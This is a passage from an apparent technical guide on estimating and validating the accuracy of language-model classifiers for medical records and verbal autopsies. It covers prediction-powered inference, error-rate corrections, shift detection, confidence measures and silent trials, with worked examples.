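2. People label a random sample of the records.
3. An analyst compares the share of malaria in the people's labels with the share in the model's labels for the same sample. The difference estimates the model's average error.
4. The analyst adds this difference to the model's share among the records that nobody labelled.

estimated share = model's share in unlabelled records + (people's share in sample − model's share in sample)

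Suppose there are 10,400 deaths and physicians label 400. They attribute 80 to malaria (20%). The model attributes 88 of the same deaths to malaria (22%), because it finds 72 of the 80 and wrongly adds 16 others. Among the other 10,000 deaths, the model attributes 2,400 to malaria (24%). The estimated share of deaths due to malaria is 24% + (20% − 22%), or 22%.

This is higher than the physicians' 20% because the model assigned malaria more often in the unlabelled records than in the sample. The sample probably contained slightly too few malaria deaths by chance, and the model's labels help correct for that.

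Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the estimate. It can be written as:

variance = s × (1 − s) / unlabelled records + (e − b²) / labelled records

Here s is the share of records that the model assigns to the category, e is the share of its labels that are wrong, and b is its average signed error. In the example, the variance is 0.24 × 0.76 / 10,000 + (0.06 − 0.02²) / 400, or 0.000167, which gives a 95% margin of 2.5 percentage points. Without the model, the 400 labels would give a margin of 3.9 points, and reaching 2.5 points would take more than 900 labels.

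A poor model can make the result less precise than the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the model's contribution by a tuning weight, λ:

estimated share = people's share in sample + λ × (model's share in unlabelled records − model's share in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the labels alone. The table shows the margins for three hypothetical models when malaria causes 20% of deaths and physicians label 400 of 10,400 deaths.

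| Model | Labels alone | Original method (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% | ±3.9 points | ±2.5 points | ±2.3 points |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 85% | ±3.9 points | ±3.9 points | ±3.2 points |
| Sensitivity 60%, specificity 75% | ±3.9 points | ±5.1 points | ±3.7 points |

The benefit is large only for the best of the three. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package for calculating in advance how many labels a study needs, and warns that treating predictions as true labels leads people to plan samples that are too small. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method from estimating shares to estimating a classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate.

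The method requires a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled records. It should also be a sample that nobody used to choose the prompt, because the model's errors on those records would probably be smaller than on the rest.

### GPT-4 on verbal autopsies

Fan and colleagues applied this approach to verbal autopsies in 2024. They gave GPT-4 only the families' narratives and asked it to choose among five broad groups of causes of death. It returned "unclassified" for the 1,503 narratives that contained no useful information. In Uttar Pradesh, the site they report in detail, its accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the best of four models trained on the other five sites.

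The researchers then kept the true causes for 20% of the site's deaths, at most about 280, and used each model's labels for the rest. They wanted to estimate how the odds of each group of causes change with age, so they extended PPI++ to regressions with more than two categories. The corrected estimates recovered the results obtained with the full set of true causes, whichever model supplied the labels.

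Without the correction, two of the trained models gave results far from the truth. GPT-4's results were closer, but so were those of a simple method that had the lowest F1 of the models compared. A model's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how much its labels would distort the analysis. Fan and colleagues spent $3,000 on GPT-4 and almost nothing on the simple models, and they conclude that a few good local labels are essential whatever the model. The price of running a model matters less now. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* reports a cost of about 42 cents for scoring 5,294 essays with GPT-4o mini.

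### Correcting totals with a misclassification matrix

Another method uses the model's sensitivity and specificity. The share of records that a model assigns to a category consists of true cases it finds and other records it wrongly adds:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

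true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the malaria example, the observed share is 24%, sensitivity is 90% (72 / 80), and specificity is 95% (304 / 320). The true share is then (0.24 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 22.4%, close to the 22% from prediction-powered inference.

Corrections for known errors can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a fine-tuned language model to 2,977 British police incident logs. The model labelled 12.8% of them as showing evidence of substance misuse. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found reduced the estimate to 5.0%, with an interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

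With a random local sample, prediction-powered inference is a better choice than the Rogan-Gladen correction, because Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that it is more precise in large samples. For the three models in the table above, the Rogan-Gladen margins would be 2.9, 5.7 and 12.7 points. Results in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) imply that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the Rogan-Gladen correction to be more precise than the human labels alone.

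Unlike prediction-powered inference, the Rogan-Gladen method can use labels from a site with a different case mix. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% everywhere, and malaria causes 40% of deaths at site A and 5% at site B. The model classifies 41% of deaths as malaria at A, one point too high, and 18% at B. With A's labels, prediction-powered inference would subtract that one point from B's figure and estimate 17%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 5%. Lee and colleagues confirm this difference in simulations.

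### When borrowed error rates mislead

The correction works at site B only because the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same at both sites, as in pure label shift. In practice, sensitivity can differ widely between sites. In a study of verbal autopsies by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 identified 81% of tuberculosis deaths in Andhra Pradesh and 35% in Dar es Salaam. Suppose tuberculosis causes 100 of every 1,000 deaths in Dar es Salaam, and GPT-5's specificity is 97% at both sites.

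| Tuberculosis deaths per 1,000, Dar es Salaam | |
|---|---|
| True number | 100 |
| GPT-5's uncorrected count (35 found, 27 wrongly added) | 62 |
| Corrected with the local sensitivity of 35% | 100 |
| Corrected with Andhra Pradesh's sensitivity of 81% | 41 |

Correcting the count with the borrowed sensitivity makes it less accurate, raising the number of missed deaths from 38 to 59.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such errors grow as the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, gets smaller. The paper is about language models that grade other models' answers, but the arithmetic is the same. In one test on biology questions, borrowed error rates made the better of two models appear, with high confidence, to be the worse one. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model being compared before sharing them.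 For a classifier at several sites, this means labelling records at each site, so borrowing the rates no longer saves much work.

Estimates for rare categories are especially sensitive to errors in specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, its sensitivity was 61/70 (87.1%) and its specificity was 91/94 (96.8%). A classifier with that specificity labels 3.2% of negatives as positive, so the formula gives a negative estimate if the classifier labels less than 3.2% of all items as positive. The researchers replaced negative estimates with zero.

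Suppose a category makes up 2% of records and a classifier has exactly these error rates. The classifier would assign 4.9% of records to the category. Correcting that figure would give 3.2% if the specificity estimate were one point too high, and 0.8% if it were one point too low. With 94 negative pairs, the 95% interval for specificity runs from 91% to 99%, so a sample of that size is far too small for correcting the estimated share of a 2% category.

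### Matrices for particular countries

With more than two categories, the misclassification matrix replaces sensitivity and specificity:

observed share of category j = sum over all categories i of (true share of i × rate at which the model assigns j to records of i)

There is one such equation for each category, and software solves them together for the true shares. This works only if the model assigns a different mix of labels to each category. If it assigns the same mix to sepsis deaths as to deaths from premature birth, no calculation can separate the two. A list of 34 causes has 34 × 33, or 1,122, possible kinds of error, and few sites have enough labelled deaths to estimate them all.

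Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, reduce the number of error rates to estimate by assuming a typical pattern of errors. Their basic model gives each cause an "intrinsic accuracy", the chance that a program recognises it from its symptoms, and a "pull", the chance that the program chooses it when recognition fails. If a program recognises 20% of sepsis deaths and prematurity has a pull of 40%, the program labels 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, of sepsis deaths as prematurity. With six causes, the basic model requires 11 numbers instead of 30. The full method lets error rates differ from this pattern, and from the average across countries, where there are enough deaths to show the difference.

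They applied it to 1,379 newborns and 1,080 young children in seven countries in Africa and South Asia. Expert panels had determined the causes of death, as in the GPT-4o study of six African countries. The programs were InSilicoVA, InterVA and EAVA, which is rule-based, and none of them was a language model. EAVA's sensitivity for sepsis and related infections in newborns ranged from 6% in South Africa to 31% in Kenya. This is partly due to the order of its rules. Of 61 such deaths, 37 met its criteria for sepsis, but it assigned sepsis to only two because the other 35 also met the criteria for a cause higher on its list.

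Matrices for individual countries matched the observed error rates better than a pooled matrix, with an average discrepancy 34% to 38% smaller for newborns and 13% to 24% smaller for children. In an analysis combining all three programs, the team then used the matrices for Mozambique to correct the results of a national survey with 1,192 newborn deaths.

| Newborn deaths in Mozambique | Uncorrected share | Corrected share | 95% interval |
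|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, meningitis and other infections | 26% | 58% | 47% to 68% |
| Prematurity | 29% | 12% | 6% to 18% |
| Complications during birth | 25% | 13% | 6% to 22% |

The correction changes the leading cause of death from prematurity to infection, which could change what a ministry spends money on. But the corrected shares depend on the assumption that the programs make the same errors on the survey deaths as at the surveillance sites. Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this without reference diagnoses for the survey deaths, whose true causes are unknown.

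*VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's software, which includes these matrices and also accepts a matrix for any other classifier. Researchers with local labels could therefore use it to correct GPT-5's totals. By default, the software leaves a category uncorrected if the classifier assigns that category at nearly the same rate whatever the true cause.

The published examples show how easy it is to borrow error rates too freely. In India and Nepal, physicians had diagnosed the causes of newborn deaths from interviews. The team had no matrix for physicians, so it used EAVA's on the grounds that the two methods are similar. Neither country was among the seven with reference data, so the error rates came from a different classifier and from different countries.

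### Better totals, same decisions

None of these methods corrects the labels on individual records. They can estimate that infections caused more than twice as many newborn deaths in Mozambique as the programs reported, but they don't show which of the deaths labelled as prematurity were really infections.

This may not matter to a ministry that only needs totals. Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues argue that verbal autopsies can give accurate totals even when a program's sensitivity is below 50%, if its errors follow a consistent pattern. But a corrected total doesn't help a hospital that treats patients according to their labels. The hospital needs to know the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value, and if these are too low, it needs a better classifier or a person to check the labels.

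### Errors in the reference labels

All these calculations treat the local labels as correct. When a category is rare, even a careful reader's errors can make a good model look bad. Suppose 200 of 10,000 records are true cases, and a reader recognises 90% of them but wrongly marks 1% of the other records. The reader then marks 180 true cases and 98 false ones. A perfect model would find only 180 of the 278 records marked as cases, so its measured sensitivity would be 65%.

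Labelling errors can also make a model look better than it is. A reader who sees the model's answer first may accept it in doubtful cases, so readers should label records without seeing the model's answers. A reader and a model may also make the same mistake, such as taking an old fall for a new one. Rechecking only the records on which they disagree leaves these shared mistakes in place and so tends to raise the model's score.

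Some reference labels are incomplete because the test behind them misses cases. *Evaluation of six different tests for Schistosoma haematobium diagnosis* describes a study of a parasitic infection among schoolchildren in Pemba. The researchers planned to screen 1,200 students and expected to find 60 infections by testing one urine sample from each, and 70 after testing five samples per participant. If the labels came from a single sample, a better test that found all 70 would appear to give ten false alarms.

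In other cases no single label is right. Many young children die of several conditions at once, and Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues note that a verbal autopsy may identify a later cause in the chain while the reference label gives the first one. The comparison then counts a partly correct answer as an error.

Grouping the categories after diagnosis can also introduce mistakes. Fan and colleagues give malaria as an example of a communicable disease, but their appendix table, which sorts the 34 causes into five groups, lists it as non-communicable. If the analysis followed that table, it counted GPT-4 as wrong whenever the model correctly classified a malaria death as communicable. Prediction-powered inference can't detect such a mistake, because it estimates the result that the reference labels would give for all the records, even if those labels are wrong.

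A hospital can find some of these errors with little effort by having a specialist recheck a random sample of the reader's labels. In the example with 278 supposed cases, a specialist who rechecked 100 of them would find about 35 false ones, but none of the 20 cases that the reader missed. To estimate the number of missed cases, the specialist would also have to check some of the records that the reader marked as negative.

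## What unlabelled records can and cannot reveal

A hospital usually has thousands of unlabelled records before anyone has time to label a few hundred. It can run the model on them and compare the records, the answers and the model's confidence with those from a site where someone has already tested the model. The hospital can use this comparison to decide where to look for errors, but it can't estimate the model's accuracy without also making an assumption about how the two sites' records and labels are related.

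### Whether the records look different

One check is to train a second classifier to tell the two sites' records apart. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, describe the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of records from the tested site and the new one, and split each set in half.
2. Train the classifier on the first halves to predict which site a record came from.
3. Have it guess the site of every record in the second halves.
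4. Test whether it is right more often than the 50% expected by chance.

If the second halves contain 200 records in total, an accuracy above about 57% is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20,000 records, 50.7% is enough. A large enough sample will therefore reveal a difference between almost any two hospitals, even if they differ only in the layout of their forms.

Hospitals can also compare the model's answers. If the model marks 12% of 1,000 notes as positive at one hospital and 18% of 1,000 at another, a chi-squared test shows that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In experiments on images, Rabanser and colleagues detected changes best by comparing a trained classifier's outputs. But the second hospital still doesn't know whether the disease is more common there or the model is raising more false alarms.

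Neither test shows whether a difference is harmful. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such tests raise unnecessary alarms. The study used 14 datasets in which the data had changed in some way, and models that classify rows of a table. A change counted as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, as seven of the 14 did. Each detector's threshold was set to give a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing had changed. The table shows the results averaged over the datasets in each group.

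| Detector | Alarm rate, harmful changes | Alarm rate, harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, which compares the inputs | 94% | 83% |
| BBSD, which compares the model's output probabilities | 88% | 53% |
| CALD, the method that the paper proposes (with the TabICL model) | 95% | 43% |

MMD raised an alarm nearly every time, whether or not the change mattered. On one dataset of personal incomes, 12 of the 15 existing detectors tested almost always raised an alarm, even though accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the changed data.

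Nguyen and colleagues explain that a detector responds to any change in the mix of records, but under covariate shift accuracy falls only if the records that the model gets wrong become more common. If a hospital has twice as many elderly patients as the test site, and the model is equally accurate for old and young, the detector will find a large difference that has no effect on accuracy. CALD reduces this problem by briefly retraining part of the model, which a hospital can't do with most commercial language models. CALD still almost always raised false alarms on two of the harmless datasets.

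A classifier that separates the sites is still useful for choosing which records to read. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the records that it most confidently assigns to the new site and checking the model's answers on those. If the model does badly, the hospital has found a problem with an unfamiliar kind of record. But accuracy on these records does not estimate accuracy across the hospital's records, because these are the least typical.

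### The spread of the model's scores

A model that can't do a task sometimes gives nearly the same answer for every record. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested whether users could detect such failures in advance by looking for this pattern. They took 31 public datasets on subjects such as income, heart disease and poisonous mushrooms, and converted up to 1,000 rows of each into text. Four language models then answered a two-option question about each row, such as whether a patient had diabetes. Each model's risk score was the probability it gave to the positive answer. The models also predicted other columns of the same tables, for a total of 316 tasks.

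The spread is the standard deviation of the risk scores across all rows of a task, so calculating it requires no labels. If half the scores are 0.1 and half are 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.4. If all the scores are between 0.45 and 0.55, it is at most 0.05.

The spread was the best guide to a model's AUROC among the measures that Ren and colleagues tried. On the 31 original tasks, it accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUROC between tasks for GPT-4o (R² = 0.605) and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B (R² = 0.270). GPT-4o-mini's average AUROC was 0.72 over all 316 tasks, but it was 0.84 on tasks where the standard deviation was at least 0.4. There were clear exceptions, and the researchers recommend using the spread to screen out unpromising tasks, not to replace a test on labelled data.

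Two other methods worked less well. Asking a model to predict its own performance from a description of the task was uninformative for the smaller models and somewhat informative for GPT-4o. A model's performance on other columns of the same table was also a poor guide to its performance on the target column. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUROC was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks within a dataset. A hospital therefore can't treat a model's success at predicting reliably recorded facts, such as patients' age or smoking, as evidence that it will predict something else.

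The spread also doesn't reveal whether a model's risk scores are consistently too high or too low, as they often were within a task. Llama-3.1-8B ranked breast tumours very well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but its probabilities were wrong by 43 percentage points on average. If every score were 0.2 too high, the standard deviation would not change, but the estimated share of positive cases would be 20 percentage points too high.

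All these results compare different tasks, not the same task at different sites. The closest to a site comparison is the prediction of long taxi rides in Bogotá, Mexico City and Quito. GPT-4o's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.91 in all three cities, so there was no drop in performance that the spread could have detected.

The spread of scores is also likely to mislead when sites differ in case mix. A perfect model scores every true case 1 and every other record 0, so the standard deviation of its scores is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of true cases. That is 0.50 at a site where half the records are positive and 0.22 at a site where 5% are, even though the model is perfect at both. A hospital that sees a narrow spread should consider whether the condition is rare there.

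### Confidence in individual answers

Low model confidence might identify individual records that someone should check, and a fall in average confidence might be a sign that the model does worse at the new site. Both uses depend on how the software obtains the confidence.

Cook and Song compared several methods of measuring a model's confidence on the same records. The simplest is to ask the model for a percentage or for one of five phrases from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". In sampling, the model answers ten times with some randomness, and its confidence is the share of runs that give the most common answer. The other methods use token probabilities. The software can calculate the probability of each permitted label from its tokens and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. Or it can show the model its own answer, ask whether that answer is true or false, and compare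 the probabilities of the two replies.

The table gives averages for nine of the eleven models. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

| Source of the confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten repeated answers | 0.57 | 25 points |
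| Percentage, stated after the answer | 0.66 | 21 points |
| Five-step scale, stated after the answer | 0.64 | 15 points |
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.74 | 23 points |
| Probability of the label's tokens | 0.76 | 22 points |

Methods based on token probabilities generally reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for sampling and for most methods that ask the model to state its confidence. The best result was 0.80, for Qwen 3.5 9B, a fairly small open model. Methods based on token probabilities can help reviewers choose which answers to check first, but many wrong answers will still have high confidence.

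The five-step scale had the best calibration but was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 72% of records and reports 72% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify which answers are wrong. Calibration is also easier than separation to fix with a few labelled records, because rescaling the confidences can correct their level but can't improve their order.

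Cook and Song used one English prompt for each method and dataset and did not compare sites. Their best methods also require token probabilities, which companies do not always provide. Without them, a hospital has to rely on stated confidence or sampling.

A model's stated confidence can be useless. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B to predict acute kidney injury from 300 patients' hospital data.

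| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49% | 86% |
| Zero-shot, with hints from a trained model | 52% | 86% |
| Four worked examples | 68% | 94% |
| Four worked examples and hints | 75% | 94% |

The model's stated confidence changed with the format of the prompt but hardly at all with accuracy. With the zero-shot prompt, the model correctly identified none of the patients with kidney injury, yet its average confidence was 86%. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right predictions from wrong ones. A high average confidence is therefore not evidence of accuracy until someone has compared it with labels. This result comes from one small model, several generations old, on one task, so stated confidence may be informative in other cases.

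### Confidence when the right answer is missing

At a new site, a local disease may be missing from the model's list of categories. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) created a similar situation with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replacing each correct answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

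| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" after removal | Stated confidence after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | over 99% |

GPT-5's confidence fell, as it should have, but by only 12 points, even though most of its remaining answers were wrong. Llama 3's stated confidence rose, but its token probabilities were much more informative, averaging only 28% for the chosen answer. The researchers could not obtain token probabilities for GPT-5.

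The test is somewhat unfair, because a doctor who knew the right answer and saw that it was missing might also reject "insufficient information". The question does contain enough information, so "none of the above" would have been a better option. The result still suggests that a model's stated confidence may not reveal when a disease is missing from the list.

### Turning confidence into an estimate of accuracy

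Some methods also estimate a model's accuracy at the new site. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple one, average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model is 80% accurate at the labelled site. The analyst sets a confidence threshold, say 0.7, so that 80% of the model's answers there are above it. If 65% of its answers at the new site are above 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 65%.

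In tests on image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The models were conventional classifiers trained on each task, so the result may not carry over to a zero-shot language model. The method also requires confidence that varies with accuracy. Qwen's confidence on kidney injury was nearly constant, so the method would give much the same estimate for every hospital.

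*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains an estimator on many earlier cases where both the change in the data and the model's accuracy are known. The paper applies it to image classification and to translating questions into database queries. The estimator compares the new data with the model's training data. A hospital using a commercial language model can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the model's training data.

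### Disagreement between prompts or models

A hospital can also give the same records to two models, or to one model with two prompts, and count how often the answers differ. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, did this with 1,500 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, using GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. Both models were given three prompts that asked for the same information. One described the task in prose, one told the model to quote evidence before answering, and one was a questionnaire.

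For 17 findings, such as kidney injury or a referral to palliative care, the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not documented". Agreement between prompts was moderate, with a median kappa of 0.68 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 for the smaller model. In a larger sample labelled by the smaller model, 69% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". After Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the median kappa rose to 0.91 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for the smaller model. Across prompts, the models were mostly consistent about whether a finding was present, but inconsistent about whether a doctor had ruled it out or not mentioned it. A hospital can check for this without labels and so learn which instruction to clarify.

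The models also chose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. With GPT-5.4, changing the prompt changed the answer for about 12% of summaries. Switching models while keeping the same prompt changed it for 46% to 48%, even though both models come from the same company.

Disagreement sets a minimum on the number of errors. If each summary has one correct main reason, at least one of the two models is wrong whenever they differ. When they differ on 46% of summaries, their error rates must add up to at least 46%, so at least one model is wrong on 23% or more, though the disagreement doesn't show which one.

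Agreement between two models does not put an upper limit on their error rates, because sharing more errors makes them agree more often. Suppose two models each get 20% of yes/no answers wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of records and are both wrong on 4%. If they make exactly the same errors, they never disagree and are both wrong on 20%.

Different models and prompts are likely to produce some of the same errors. Models learn from similar texts, so they can acquire the same shortcuts and expectations about which diseases are common. When a note leaves something out, every model lacks that information. Different prompts for one task usually contain the same category definitions, so a definition that doesn't match local practice can cause the same errors with every prompt. In the study by Ren and colleagues, tasks that were hard for GPT-4o-mini also tended to be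 hard for Llama-3.1-8B. The two models' results were more closely related to each other than to those of a conventional classifier trained on the data.

People can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. Before the main comparison, Murin had GPT-5.4 revise the questionnaire prompt where its answers often differed from those of the other two prompts. These disagreements fell from 547 to 75, but nobody compared the new answers with human labels. Murin states that agreement measures whether an answer is stable, not whether it is correct. All the notes came from one hospital, so the audit can't show whether disagreement rises at sites where accuracy falls.

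### Why no method works without an assumption

Suppose two hospitals have the same 1,000 notes, and in 200 of them the patient quit smoking within the past month. Hospital A defines these patients as former smokers, while hospital B defines them as current smokers. The model answers "former smoker" for all 200 and correctly classifies 760 of the other 800 patients. Its accuracy is 96% at hospital A and 76% at hospital B.

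The notes are identical at both hospitals, so the model's answers, confidence and disagreements with other models are identical too. Any method that uses only this information, including every check described so far, must produce the same estimate for both hospitals, and that estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. The best compromise, 86%, is ten points off at each hospital.

Two real hospitals never have identical notes, but the argument only requires that nothing in the notes reveals which definition the hospital uses. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that without assumptions, the labels at the new site could be anything, so an estimate could be wrong by any amount. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that an analyst can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at a new site only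 if the data and the assumptions together determine how likely each label is, given the record. They conclude that every estimation method relies on an assumption about the shift, even if its developers don't state it.

### What different assumptions imply

Analysts usually assume either covariate shift or label shift. Either assumption makes an estimate possible, but the two can give very different estimates from the same data. In the example below, the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% at site A, where 20% of labelled records are true cases. At site B, which has no labels, the model marks 38% of records as positive. To keep the arithmetic short, the analyst uses the model's answer as the only feature of each record.

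| | Site A, measured | Site B, assuming covariate shift | Site B, assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records marked positive | 16% | 38% | 38% |
| True cases | 20% | 34% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 83% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 85% | 74% |

Under covariate shift, an answer is as likely to be right at site B as at site A. At site A, 75% of the positive answers and 90.5% of the negative ones are right, so accuracy at site B is 0.38 × 75% + 0.62 × 90.5%, or 85%. Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the true share of positive records as (0.38 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1), or 60%, so accuracy is 0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 95%, or 74%.

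The unlabelled records fit both columns equally well. Garg and colleagues prove the same point with an example in which any method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou propose a weaker assumption, sparse joint shift, which lets the case mix and a few features change together. For example, a disease might become more common in some age groups and rarer in others, while patients of the same age with the same disease still have similar symptoms. On real datasets, their method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. The method works only if the unchanged features differ enough between categories. If more than half of the features may have changed, unlabelled data may not be enough to determine accuracy.

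### Whether anyone can check the assumption

Unlabelled records can sometimes refute an assumption. In the example above, the model marks 5% of non-cases and 60% of true cases as positive, so under label shift it should mark between 5% and 60% of all records as positive. If it marked 70% at site B, and the sample was large enough to rule out chance, its sensitivity or specificity must have changed. A classifier that distinguishes site A's records from site B's can also reveal kinds of records that never occurred at site A, for which covariate shift gives no estimate.

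Unlabelled records can't confirm an assumption about which kind of shift has occurred. At 38%, the data are compatible with label shift, covariate shift and many mixtures of the two. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in the records, the labels, the records within each label, and the labels given the record. Only the test for changes in the records can run without labels from the new site.

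Knowledge from outside the records can make an assumption more or less plausible. In the study of COVID-19 symptoms, readers at both sites followed the same guidelines and labelled only what the notes contained, so the same note would probably have got the same label at either site. Covariate shift is therefore a reasonable assumption for that study, but much less so for verbal autopsies, where the same account of fever and fast breathing may usually mean malaria in one region and pneumonia in another.

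A hospital can therefore learn something by comparing its labelling rules with those of the test site, but its rules may not match how its staff label records. To check, the hospital needs labelled local records, and it could also use a random sample of them to measure the model's accuracy directly.

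## Testing before deployment and deciding whether to rely on the model

Labelled local records stop being a fair test of a model once someone has used them to improve the prompt. It therefore makes sense to settle the prompt and the choice of model on other sites' records first. A workable order is:

1. Staff decide what they will do with each label and how much harm each kind of error would cause.
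2. They set a minimum score for each critical category before anyone sees a result.
3. Developers write the prompt using records from some sites only.
4. They score the model at other sites, whose records they have not seen.
5. The new site runs a silent trial, in which the model labels live records but nobody acts on its answers.
6. Staff compare the results with the minimum scores and decide.

At a hypothetical hospital, nurses sort about 4,000 referral letters from family doctors every three months into routine, urgent, suspected cancer and same-day care. The hospital wants a language model to do this instead. The worst common error would be to label a suspected cancer as routine, because the patient would wait months for an appointment. A false alarm would only take up an appointment that someone else could have used.

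An audit shows that the nurses recognise about 85% of suspected cancers, so the hospital requires the model to do at least as well. A lucky sample could make a worse model look good enough, so the lower end of the 95% interval must reach 85%. The hospital sets minimums of 90% for same-day care, 80% for urgent letters and 90% for overall accuracy. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* also recommends validation before use, with explicit go/no-go thresholds.

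### What to hold out when nothing is trained

Even without training, developers can fit a classifier too closely to the records they use to set it up. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 100 letters about suspected cancer, and every prompt has a true sensitivity of 85%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best score would average about 91% by luck. In practice the prompts would tend to fail on the same letters, so the inflation would be smaller.

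The records used for scoring therefore must not influence the wording of the prompt or its worked examples. The same applies to the other choices:

- The category list. If developers merge two categories because the model confuses them at the test site, the score there rises although the model reads the letters no better.
- The threshold. A cut-off that gives 90% sensitivity on the test records may give less on new ones.
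- Recalibration. If Chen and colleagues had fitted GPT-5's probability weights on deaths in Pemba instead of at the other five sites, the recalibration that failed there would probably have looked like a success.
- The choice of model. A hospital that tries five models on its own letters and reports the best score has the same problem as one that tries 20 prompts.

A leave-one-site-out test is harder to run with prompts than with trained models. Software can train a new model from scratch in each round, but a person who has read a site's letters can't forget them when writing the next prompt. A simpler test is to write one prompt using letters from some sites and score it on letters from the rest. The invented hospital belongs to a network with five others, so the developers write the prompt using letters from three of them and score it on letters from the other two. The model finds 93% and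 91% of suspected cancers at those two hospitals.

Good results at held-out sites are evidence only about similar sites. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening*, trained a model on videos of children from sites in three Chinese provinces. Its AUROC for telling autistic children from typically developing ones was 0.953 in cross-validation and averaged 0.961 at six held-out sites. This is impressive, but every site used the same tasks, lighting and camera positions. A clinic that films differently would be a harder test.

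### The silent trial

*STEP* (2026) defines a silent trial as running a frozen AI system on live clinical data in its intended setting while hiding its predictions from clinicians. Testing on old records can't fully replace this. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside medical record systems, notes that a silent trial checks whether the model is connected to the right data. The trial can also expose a badly chosen test set, such as one that excludes patients based on facts that weren't yet known when the model would have run. For example, an archive of referral letters might contain only those that led to an appointment.

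A model's performance can drop sharply when it moves from old records to live ones. In 2022, *The silent trial* described a model for predicting whether a blockage was causing an infant's kidney to swell. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 on old records to 0.50 on live ones, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the two sets of data differed in the children's ages, which kidney was affected, and the image format. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent trial data. This was not a language model, but a new note template could cause a similar drop in one.

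The trial has to match the conditions of actual use, including the language. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its intended users work in a Swahili-speaking setting, but its developers tested it only in English and say it must be validated in Swahili before it is used there.

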